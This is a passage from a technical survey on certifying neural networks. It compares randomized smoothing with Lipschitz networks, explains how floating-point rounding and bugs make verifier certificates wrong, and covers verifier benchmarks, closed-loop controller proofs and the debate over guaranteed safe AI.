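| 1.0 | 3.20 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the cap on the certified radius, which at σ = 0.25 rules out a certificate at a radius of 1, however robust the classifier is. The table also shows that the two headline figures, 71.1% and 54.3%, belong to different classifiers. Users have to choose σ in advance, and if they want certificates at a radius of 2, they must accept a clean accuracy of 60%.

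At a radius of 3, the diffusion method did worse than the best earlier method, which certified 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when an image is very noisy, the diffusion model adds details that were not in the original, and that these details resemble the wrong class.

### The problem with the maximum norm

All these radii are Euclidean. Much verification work instead limits the largest change to any single pixel value (the maximum norm). A change of ε to each of d values has a Euclidean length of ε√d, so a Euclidean radius R covers only changes of up to R/√d per value. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so the radius in the maximum norm is only about 1/388 of R.

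The conversion works fairly well for small images. On CIFAR-10, √d is 55, so a Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers every change of up to 2/255 per value. Carlini and colleagues' best classifier at that radius had 65.5% certified accuracy and 91.2% clean accuracy. The certified CNN-7 had 66.0% and 83.5% at 2/255, without extra training data or sampling error in its proofs. Covering changes of up to 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. Carlini and colleagues' best figure at a radius of 1 is 36.4%, barely above the 35.5% that CNN-7 achieves at 8/255. Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows, so their method almost certainly does worse than CNN-7 at 8/255.

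*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) showed that switching to a different kind of noise helps very little if the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels. One example is a base classifier that adds up all d values and compares the total with a threshold. Noise with standard deviation σ typically changes the total by about σ√d, whatever the shape of its distribution. An attacker who adds ε to every value changes the total by εd, and so overcomes the noise once ε is a small multiple of σ/√d. For two classes and a 99% vote, the paper's general bound allows a radius of at most 7.1σ/√d, while Gaussian noise already certifies 2.3σ/√d.

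*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption of independence. For a certificate to hold for every base classifier, shifting the noise by any permitted change must leave its distribution almost the same. Otherwise, the shift could change some base classifier's answer. The permitted changes include at least d/2 shifts at right angles to one another, each about ε√d long, and the noise must be wide enough to hide all of them. Its variance must therefore grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. Blum and colleagues conclude that using Gaussian noise and dividing the radius by √d is already close to optimal.

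Certifying changes of 8/255 per value on ImageNet would require a Euclidean radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, this radius requires σ = 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

The choice of noise matters more in other norms. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) works out which shape of noise suits a given set of perturbations. If the limit is on the sum of all the changes, the best shape is a cube, which means adding uniform noise to each pixel. At a radius of 3 in that norm, uniform noise certified 29.2% of CIFAR-10 images in the 2026 comparison, while Laplace noise certified about 7%.

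### Can smoothing escape the limit?

Cohen and colleagues argued that larger images tolerate more noise. If an image is an enlarged copy of a smaller one, averaging each block of four by four pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four. The user can then make σ four times as large, which cancels the loss from dividing by √d. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images at three resolutions, and certified radii grew with resolution, even in the maximum norm. But people usually use larger images because the task needs the detail. When they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at the same σ, the typical Euclidean radius was not much larger on ImageNet, so the radius in the maximum norm shrank almost as fast as 1/√d.

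A more promising reply is that these theorems cover only certificates that must work for every base classifier with given vote shares. A method that uses more information about the network could certify more. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes one such attempt, double sampling, which also measures the vote under a second noise distribution. Double sampling adds computation to randomized smoothing, which already needs a lot.

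Some papers extend the worry to Euclidean distance, but there it applies only if the total length of the noise has to stay fixed as images get larger. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound on the certified Euclidean radius with a factor of 5/√d and infers that the radius shrinks as d grows. However, the bound multiplies this factor by the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the ball's radius grows like σ√d, so the √d factors cancel and leave a limit of about 5σ.

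### Smoothing and Lipschitz networks compared

LipNeXt and smoothing both have ImageNet results at a Euclidean radius of 1:

| | Smoothed ResNet-50 (2019) | Diffusion denoiser and classifier (2022) | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 57% | 77.1% | 41.0% |
| Certified accuracy | 37% | 54.3% | 22.4% |
| Evaluations per certificate | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Test images | 500 | 1,000 | not stated |
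| Chance of a false certificate from sampling | up to 0.1% per image | up to 0.1% per image | none |

Smoothing is far ahead on certified accuracy. The 2019 version certified more images than LipNeXt did seven years later, and the 2022 version certified more than twice as many. These gaps are too large to be sampling error in the test set, which is only about 3 percentage points for 1,000 images. LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of images at a radius of 36/255, while the denoising method certifies 71.1% at a radius more than three times as large.

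The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10. With generated training images, LipNeXt certifies 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). Carlini and colleagues' best classifier certifies 79.3% at 0.25, so its figure at 0.14 must be at least that high. Smoothing does better at larger radii, certifying 65.5% at 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at 0.42.

Smoothing probably does better because it does not restrict the network. The classifier in the 2022 system is a transformer, and most attempts to compute a useful Lipschitz constant for a transformer fail because of its attention layers. With smoothing, the classifier only needs to be accurate on denoised images, which is close to what its developers had already trained it to do.

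Lipschitz networks have an equally large advantage in computation, because they need only a single run to certify an image. With smoothing, Cohen and colleagues' program took 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per noisy image for their much larger combined model, so 10,000 copies would take about four hours on one GPU. A vehicle that has to react to each camera frame could use a Lipschitz network's certificate immediately, whereas smoothing could at best certify the frame long after the vehicle had to react.

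## When is a certificate wrong?

The theorems behind certificates are about real numbers, but computers run both the networks and the verifiers with limited precision, so a certificate can be false even when the theorem behind it is true. Programming mistakes can also make a certificate false, and they can be at least as harmful.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits of each number and rounds off the rest after every operation. Between 16,777,216 and twice that number, the format can store only even whole numbers, so adding 0.6 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216.

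Suppose someone adds two units to the example network that always output M = 16,777,216, with output weights of 1 and −1. They cancel, so in real arithmetic the network still computes s. At the input (0.6, 0), the two original units each return 0.6, and the result depends on the order in which the program adds the four numbers:

| Order of addition | Result |
|---|---|
| M − M, then + 0.6, then + 0.6 | 1.2 |
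| M + 0.6, then + 0.6, then − M | 0 |
| 0.6 + 0.6, then + M, then − M | 2 |

In the second row, each 0.6 disappears when the program adds it to M. In the third row, M + 1.2 rounds up to M + 2. If an alarm sounds when the output exceeds 1.5, a correct proof about real numbers shows that no input within 0.15 of (0.6, 0) sets it off, but a program that adds in the order shown in the third row sets it off at (0.6, 0).

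The usual description of a network does not specify this order. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that fast convolution methods give different outputs depending on the numerical shortcuts they use, and that some hardware uses 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, does not record enough detail to determine which calculation will run.

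Rounding can also break a property without any unusual weights. Over the real numbers, the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x rises. But Manino and colleagues found that in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Adding 1 to the second input rounds the denominator up to 16.00000381, making the fraction smaller. The program can therefore violate monotonicity even when a proof over the real numbers is correct.

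### Attacks on verified networks

In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the margin, so most certificates should still be correct. The risk is greatest when a property only just holds, or when someone has designed the network to exploit rounding.

Researchers have demonstrated both. In 2021, Jia and Rinard found inputs where a complete verifier had declared a trained network robust, but a permitted change altered the running network's answer. The same year, Zombori and colleagues built networks with a hidden trigger that a complete verifier missed. They used very large numbers to make rounding errors matter, much as M does above.

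Szász and colleagues showed in 2025 that careful rounding inside the verifier does not solve the problem. They built networks whose behavior depends on the order and precision of the arithmetic that runs them, so a network can behave differently in use than under the verifier's assumptions. A verifier can therefore be sound about the network as a function of real numbers and still be wrong about the deployed program. Every verifier the team tested was vulnerable.

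Randomized smoothing is vulnerable too. Its theorem assumes that the base classifier cannot reliably tell which of two nearby images a noisy copy came from, but in finite precision it sometimes can. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. A pixel of 0 with noise of 0.0123 becomes 0.0123. A pixel of 1 can never become 0.0123, because noise of −0.988 gives 0.012 and the next possible value, −0.987, gives 0.013. A base classifier can use the last digits to infer something about the original pixel, and so vote differently on two images whose noisy copies should be hard to tell apart.

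Voráček and Hein showed in 2022 that this can produce false certificates. They also proposed a sound version that takes about as long to run, for images whose pixels take a limited set of values. A classifier trained in the usual way is unlikely to use such digits, so this flaw probably matters most when users don't trust the network's supplier.

### Verifying the program itself

One response is to verify the code that runs the network, including its rounding. General software verifiers already analyze C programs in this detail. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small programs whose correct verdicts were known, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

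On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. Most programs got no verdict. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Some lacked full support for mathematical functions such as tanh, but supplying the code for those functions hardly helped. For now, verifying the program is much less practical than verifying an idealised network.

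### A certifier that approved a fragile network

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), Tobler, Syeda and Murray examined the reference code for GloRo, a method that trains a classifier with an extra "not certified" class. They found three flaws, any of which could produce false certificates.

The first was a bug in the routine that computes Lipschitz constants. To exploit it, they trained an ordinary digit classifier, halved every weight in its second-to-last layer, doubled every weight in its last layer, and repeated this many times. The two changes cancel, so the network's true Lipschitz constants stay about the same, but the code computed very small ones. It reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58, yet attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified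 images. Someone could publish such a network as robust, and checking it with this code would not reveal the problem.

The second flaw was in the test that compares the margin with the Lipschitz constant. If all of an output's scores were equal, the code certified it at any radius, although a tie has a margin of zero. An attacker who knows the weights can use gradient descent to find an input that produces such an output.

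The third flaw came from rounding, which made the code compute a Lipschitz constant of zero for networks with extremely small weights. If someone halves the example network's first-layer weights 80 times and doubles its output weights 80 times, the network still computes s. But the square of 2⁻⁸⁰ is too small for the 32-bit format, which rounds it to zero. A program that computes the first layer's constant from these squares gets zero, which makes every certified radius infinite.

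### Why power iteration errs in the dangerous direction

Even without these bugs, the GloRo code could not guarantee its certificates, because it estimates the constant of each layer by power iteration. This method starts with a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, where M is the weight matrix. The vector turns towards the direction that M stretches most, and the estimate is ‖Mv‖/‖v‖.

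M cannot stretch any vector by more than its Lipschitz constant, so if the program stops early, its estimate of that constant is too low and the certified radii are too large.

Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the constant from above. It replaces M with MᵀM, then repeats this with the result. The program then takes the Frobenius norm of the final matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm is never smaller than the matrix's largest stretch. Because each replacement squares the constant, the program then takes one square root per replacement.

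Take a matrix that doubles x1 and leaves x2 unchanged, so that its constant is exactly 2. Starting power iteration from the vector (1, 1) gives these estimates:

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Both methods converge quickly here, but only the right-hand column is safe at every step. Using 1.581 instead of 2 would make every radius 26% too large. If power iteration started from (0, 1), its estimate would stay at 1. Power iteration is still suitable for training, where a good approximation is enough.

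### A certifier with its own proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a program against a formal statement of what it should do. For this certifier, the statement is that if it approves an output, no input within the given distance of the original input changes the predicted class. The program uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. Repeated multiplication would make these fractions unmanageably long, so the program shortens them to 16 decimal places at each step, computes a bound on the resulting error and adds that bound back.

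The verified certifier is almost as tight as the original code. On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, while the original code certified 95.76%. Certifying each output takes about 8 milliseconds. The Lipschitz bounds only have to be computed once per network, which took 20 minutes for a classifier of small clothing images and hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

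The larger drawback is that the certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without the added constants b. The CIFAR-10 network of this kind had a certified accuracy of 35.95% at a radius of 0.141, less than half that of LipNeXt, which has no verified certifier. Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that formally verifying a program takes about ten times the effort of writing it, and consider this prohibitive for many of the more complex robustness verifiers.

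### Testing the verifiers

Since most verifiers have no such proof, researchers test them on problems whose answers they know in advance. Ordinary benchmarks are poor for this purpose because, when no tool finds a counterexample, either the property holds or every tool has missed a violation.

SoundnessBench contains networks with counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. If a verifier reports a proof of a property that has such a counterexample, the verifier is wrong. The competition's version has 60 properties. Ladner and colleagues report that five tools each proved 14 of them and no tool proved more, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 others. This agreement is reassuring, but PyRAT found only seven counterexamples and the verifier CORA found none. Weaker competitors would therefore have had little chance of catching a false proof.

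The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of 100 logic puzzles encoded as neural networks, using the kind of encoding that was used to prove verification NP-complete. Its designer generated 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, so the correct verdict for each is known. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 correctly. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, received 14 penalties.

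Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build networks that are robust by construction but hard to verify. One of their designs passes each input number x through

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b)

which equals t whenever x lies between a and b. If the perturbation set lies in that range, whatever comes next receives the same input every time, so the network's answer cannot change. The designer can then attach a network of any size to make the verifier's work harder.

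Another design uses pairs such as ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z), which is never negative because both terms contain the same z. A verifier that bounds the terms separately ignores the shared z. If z lies between −1 and 1, it computes a lower bound of −1 instead of 0.

Troxell and colleagues report that their framework revealed several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug in popular verifiers. Every property in these tests is true, so the tests can reveal false counterexamples and timeouts but not false proofs. Detecting a false proof requires false properties, like those in SoundnessBench.

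### What the competition's error count mixes

Ladner and colleagues also publish a count of incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the regular track:

| Tool | Count |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools had none. The count combines false proofs with reports of a violation that came without a valid counterexample. False proofs are more serious because they can let an unsafe network through, whereas an invalid counterexample mostly wastes an engineer's time. Agate's developer attributes the tool's poor performance partly to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Of NeuralSAT's 94, 86 came from the sentence-classifier benchmark and eight from SoundnessBench, but the published figures do not show how many were false proofs.

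A low penalty count is weak evidence of soundness. The organisers penalise a proof only if another tool submits a valid counterexample, so a false proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds one. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs, estimates their range by optimisation and reports that a property holds if that range contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound, yet SobolBox received credit for 204 of them as proofs and only two penalties.

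The same caution applies to ACT's proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties. All ten of its penalties came from two other benchmarks, both of which contain violated properties.

### New rules for counterexamples

Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that broke the input limits by a small tolerance. This can make a true property count as false. On the square, "s is at most 2" is true, but a judge who allows an error of 0.0001 in the inputs would accept (1.0001, 0), where s = 2.0002. One tool could then earn points for proving the property and another for refuting it.

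In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. They ran the network on that input with fixed software versions and checked the output. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was correct and counted against any tool that had reported a proof. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got full points, but the counterexample did not count against other tools.

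Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. The reference run is itself a floating-point calculation, so for an input very close to the limit, the verdict might differ on another computer.

### Outward rounding and checkable proofs

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With three digits, 2/3 becomes the range from 0.666 to 0.667, which contains the true value. This makes the ranges slightly wider, and every operation needs controlled rounding, which is harder to combine with the fast GPU libraries that modern verifiers rely on. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for calculations on a CPU. PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in the 2025 competition, according to Kaulen and colleagues, but on one with a GPU in 2026.

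Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's arithmetic but not in the network's. To cover both, the verifier must allow for every result that the running program could produce. For the example network with the two extra units, the output at (0.6, 0) could be anything from 0 to 2, so the verifier would correctly fail to prove that the alarm stays silent. Alternatively, engineers can prove the property for one specific combination of software, hardware and order of operations, but they would have to repeat the proof after changing any of these.

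Proof production aims to make proofs, like counterexamples, easy to check. The verifier records its proof in small steps, and a much simpler program checks them. For "s is at most 2.5", the proof could list the four combinations of active and inactive units, with a short calculation for each. When both units are active, for example, s = 2·x1, so x1 ≤ 1 gives s ≤ 2. The checker only has to confirm that the four cases cover the square and that each calculation is correct, and it can use exact fractions to do so.

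With such a checker, a bug in the verifier can no longer get a false proof accepted, although a bug in the checker still could. The main drawback is the size of the proofs, because a proof that required millions of cases has to record all of them. The competition does not yet require proofs in this form, though Ladner and colleagues name it as a longer-term goal.

A certificate still depends on some unverified assumptions even when the arithmetic is exact and the program is verified. The certifier written in Dafny relies on Dafny, on the compiler and on several standard facts about matrices that its proof assumes. It also assumes that the scores it receives are the network's exact outputs, but a floating-point program normally computes them, so they can have rounding errors. These errors should not matter if the margin exceeds the certifier's threshold by much more than any plausible rounding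 error, but someone has to judge how large an error is plausible.

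## Does a proved property amount to correct behaviour?

If the arithmetic is exact, the verifier has no bugs and the proof is valid, then the network has the specified property. It may still behave badly, because the property may not require the right answer, may not cover the inputs that arise in use, or may leave out how the network's output affects the machine it controls.

A classifier that labels every picture "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust, because no change to a picture changes its answer. A verifier can therefore certify it at every radius. Certified accuracy reveals the problem because it counts only correct answers, but measuring it requires labelled test images. A car on the road has no labels for what its camera sees. It could compute a certificate for each frame, but the certificate would not show whether the answer was right.

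Certificates computed in advance cover balls around the test images, and a new photograph almost never falls inside one. Even two frames taken a moment apart usually differ by more than 8 of 255 brightness steps at some pixel, for example because an edge has moved. Ideally, a specification would cover every input the network will actually meet, a set researchers call the data manifold. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) explains that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of this set, so researchers usually replace it with small regions around the training examples.

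### Rules that nobody can write down

Mangal, Nori and Orso point out in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that engineers use neural networks exactly when they have no logical specification of correctness. They have examples instead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the parallel of a physicist who could typically program a rocket-steering method she had discovered, but not the method by which she recognises her mother. Likewise, nobody can write a formula that picks out pictures of pedestrians from their pixel values. If someone found one, a program could evaluate it, and there would be little reason to train a network.

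Global rules are possible when the inputs are physical quantities. The ACAS Xu networks receive distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can state one rule that covers every intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. This rule is still partial, because it forbids the advice "clear of conflict" but allows a turn in either direction.

A rule about physical quantities also has to be translated into the numbers the network receives. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difficulty of connecting the two the embedding gap. An engineer's rule might concern an aircraft 1,500 feet away, while the network receives a rescaled number that other code has computed from sensor readings. The verifier checks the network on the rescaled numbers, so if the code divides by the wrong constant, the proof is still valid but covers the wrong range of distances.

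Mangal and colleagues conclude that properties meant to hold over the whole input space should be probabilistic. Because training is random, a network is unlikely to be right everywhere, and they think it might be reasonable to call it robust if it lacks robustness only at very unlikely inputs. The property then no longer has to hold for every input, but someone still has to supply it, along with the distribution that determines which inputs are unlikely.

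### Fog and camera movement

Local robustness can be specified without defining a pedestrian, but a ball in pixel space is a poor model of how real pictures vary. Light fog, for example, mixes every pixel with pale grey. If the fog has a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and makes up 10% of the mixture, a black pixel rises to 0.08, or about 20/255. This is far outside the usual limits of 2/255 and 8/255.

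Maximum-norm balls are even less suited to capturing movement. If a picture contains an edge between pure black and pure white, shifting the picture by one pixel changes some pixels from 0 to 1. The smallest ball around the original that contains the shifted picture therefore has ε = 1, and that ball contains every possible picture.

For uniform fog, an engineer can write down a better set. If x is the original value of a pixel and t is the share of fog, the foggy pixel is

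(1 − t)x + 0.8t

For a fixed picture, this is linear in t, so it can be added as an extra layer in front of the classifier. The verifier then has a single input, t, and needs to check only the line from the clear picture to the foggy one, however many pixels the picture has. The proof would apply only to uniform fog, though, and real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

Camera movement is harder to describe. Ladner and colleagues include the MetaRoom benchmark, in which networks classify objects in indoor scenes. Its designers used a dense three-dimensional scan to work out how the picture changes as the camera moves or turns, and gave the verifier the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, but the ranges let every pixel vary independently, so they include many pictures that no camera position could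 produce.

### Putting a generator in front of the classifier

When nobody can write a formula for a change, a network can learn it from examples. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained a generator G that takes a picture x and a list of latent inputs z, and returns an altered picture. Their perturbation set is

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

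Here another network computes μ(x) and σ(x), the centre and spread of the latent inputs that suit the picture x. Feeding the generator's output into the classifier produces one larger network, and the verifier has to show that this network's label stays the same for every z in a ball of radius δ.

Image generators often end in S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, which, unlike a ReLU, cannot be split into a few linear cases. Wu and colleagues first enclose the curve between two straight lines. If the verifier finds a counterexample that relies on a point off the curve, they add a bound made of two straight pieces that excludes this point, and run the verifier again. They repeat this until the verifier proves the property, finds a real counterexample or runs out of time.

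They tested ordinary classifiers on the first 100 images that each classified correctly, and report how many they could prove robust:

| Images | Learned change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Handwritten digits | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Handwritten digits | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
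| CIFAR-10 photographs | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The 2026 competition still included 72 problems of this kind for shear, which slants a digit. Proofs for changes of shape become much scarcer as δ grows, but the size of these changes is hard to judge because δ has no physical unit. The formula multiplies z by σ(x), which differs between pictures and generators, so δ = 0.1 does not correspond to a fixed angle of slant.

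Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how good the generator is. According to a theorem they cite, if training has gone well enough, then for a real picture and its altered version there is very probably some small z for which the generator's output lies within a distance β of the altered picture. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, so it leaves out real pictures a distance β away, and adversarial examples show that a very small distance can change a label. To cover those pictures too, a verifier would also have to prove robustness in a ball of radius β around every generated picture.

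A failed proof can be more informative than a successful one. If the verifier finds a counterexample, a person can look at the image and judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A successful proof gives no image to inspect, so people may not notice if the generator leaves out the difficult cases.

In one experiment on digits, Wu and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one whose training data included generated variations. The second had a certified accuracy of 86.6% at δ = 0.1, compared with 62.4% for the first, and the two were almost equally accurate on unaltered digits. If a generator produces unrealistic variations, though, a classifier trained on them can learn to handle them, and its certified accuracy will rise without any real-world benefit.

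A verifier can check some properties of the generator too. One competition benchmark contains generators that draw the view from a car, with another vehicle at a requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the requested distance. However, passing this check only shows that the two networks agree, and they could share a mistake because they were trained together.

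### From the network to the machine it controls

Whether a bound on a network's output ensures correct behaviour depends on how the output is used. Suppose x1 in the example network is a cart's distance to the right of its target, x2 is always zero, and each step moves the cart left by k·s, where k depends on the motor. To the right of the target, s = 2·x1, so the cart moves from x1 to (1 − 2k)·x1. With k = 0.25, the distance halves at every step. With k = 1.2, a cart that starts at 1 overshoots to −1.4, outside the square on which the proof holds. The network and its proved bound, that s is at most 2.5 on the square, are the same in both cases.

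A closed-loop proof covers the network and the machine it controls (the "plant") as one system over many steps. It can succeed even if the network makes some errors, as long as later steps correct them.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a simulated Cessna that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second, guided by a camera on its wing. From each picture, a network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A fixed rule, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, gives the steering angle. The aircraft then moves according to

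p ← p + vΔt·sin θ and θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt·tan φ

where v is the speed, Δt the time step and L the distance between the front and back wheels.

Nobody can list all the pictures that look like a runway, so the researchers trained a generator to draw them. It takes p, θ and two latent inputs, which represent differences such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Joining it to the controller replaces 128 pixel inputs with four numbers. The safety proof then works as follows:

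1. Divide the possible values of p and θ into small cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the range of steering angles that the joined network could produce, for any state in the cell and any permitted latent inputs.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next.
4. Mark the cells that are off the runway. Then mark every cell from which the aircraft could reach a marked one, and repeat until nothing changes.

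Any unmarked cell is a safe place to start. A marked cell may also be safe, because the ranges are wider than necessary. The researchers proved that, for every picture the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and approaches the centre within a few seconds.

That set of pictures is narrow, because the training pictures came from a flight simulator and showed a single 200-metre stretch of one runway. As *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes, the researchers also reduced the images from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey, and replaced the original generator with a smaller network trained to imitate it. The proof therefore applies only to pictures that this smaller network can generate.

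To measure what the generator misses, Katz, Corso and colleagues used a verifier to find, for each training picture, the closest picture the generator could produce. This showed that one of their simplified generators produced too little variety. Such a generator makes the proof easier and less valuable, because the proof covers fewer pictures. Even a generator that matches every training picture could still miss rain, glare or a different airport.

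In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tried to clarify which conditions such a proof covers. The latent inputs of earlier image generators had no direct physical meaning, so a range of inputs did not correspond to a known range of conditions. Their generator's latent inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting. It reproduced unseen simulated frames more faithfully than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many parameters.

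Akinwande and colleagues also developed a stronger verification procedure and tried it on a car that brakes for an obstacle. With grey pictures and an existing generator, the best previous verifier had left 38% of the state space unresolved, and the new procedure resolved all of it. With colour pictures and their own generator, a setting for which nobody had previously reported results, it resolved over 80%. A region also counts as resolved if the procedure finds a failure there, so these percentages do not measure safety. They add that the guarantee holds for the real system only as far as the model of the sensor and the scene is faithful.

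### When the model of motion is approximate

Closed-loop proofs depend on a model of the plant even when there is no camera. In the competition's quadrotor benchmark, the network that stands in for the quadrotor only approximates the equations of motion. The benchmark's designers used it so that the whole problem contains only ReLUs and no trigonometric functions. Another benchmark, cersyve, covers a bounded state space instead of selected regions. The verifier has to show that a system starting inside a learned safe set never leaves it. The tasks have only two to six state variables, and they too build a model of the motion into the network.

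A proved property can still hold despite some error in the model if the proof leaves a margin. For the cart with k = 0.25, let the Lyapunov function be the distance to the target. To the right of the target, the model predicts that this distance falls by x1/2 at each step. If the real movement can differ from the prediction by up to 0.01, the distance still falls whenever x1 is above 0.02, but it may not fall nearer the target.

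There is no margin to the left of the target, because s is zero there and the network never moves the cart. In the model, the cart stays still. If the real cart drifts left by 0.01 at every step, it can go from the target to the edge of the square in 100 steps. Small errors in the model are therefore tolerable only where the controller corrects them.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach to advanced AI. A guaranteed safe system would have a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The taxiing proof has the same three parts. The paper does not require the world model to be complete.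 How much detail the model needs depends on the specification and the setting, and where possible it should overestimate the range of effects that could occur.

Critics doubt that anyone can build world models accurate enough to capture the harms that matter most. A proof is about symbols, so its conclusion holds in the world only if the symbols describe the world well. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they verified that the software was free of certain faults, not that the landing would succeed.

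Biology is far harder to model. Proving that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless would seem to require simulating its effects on the human body, and one of the most advanced simulations in 2022 simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Even a perfect model would need accurate initial conditions, and a mapping project that finished in 2024 produced 1.4 petabytes of data from about a millionth of a human brain.

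Defenders reply that many useful guarantees are much narrower. To prove that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, engineers would need a reliable way to recognise those sequences, not a simulated body. A world model can also be inexact if it is conservative. In the cart example, it is enough to know that k lies between 0.1 and 0.9, because each step then multiplies a positive x1 by a number between −0.8 and 0.8, so the cart never leaves the square. Guarantees can be probabilistic too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes systems that meet their specification with a guaranteed probability.

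These replies answer the claim that every useful guarantee needs an exact simulation, but they don't show that the broadest guarantees are possible. A synthesiser that blocks a list of known pathogens might still make a new one. Allowing for more possibilities can also rule out a proof. If k might be as high as 1.2, the cart might leave the square, so no proof of safety is possible. For a car among pedestrians, a model that allows for everything people might do probably includes collisions that no controller could prevent. To get a proof, engineers have to assume that people won't do some of those things, and the guarantee no longer holds if they do.

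Work since then has mostly concentrated on the world model. The Singapore document lists world models with formal guarantees as a research aim and says that they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that support formal analysis as well as prediction, and cites work on learning models with a measurable error. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews the field and warns that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe to rely on. Errors in observations, memory or predicted motion can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated. A model that is accurate on average could still be wrong in the rare situation that causes a crash.

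The braking car example shows roughly what is possible so far. The analysis was limited to a single manoeuvre, required a simulator and several methods, and still left part of the colour version unresolved. For now, learned world models may be more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in world models also occur in real systems. Engineers can confirm such a failure by reproducing it, but no finite number of experiments can confirm that a model is right about every condition a proof covers.

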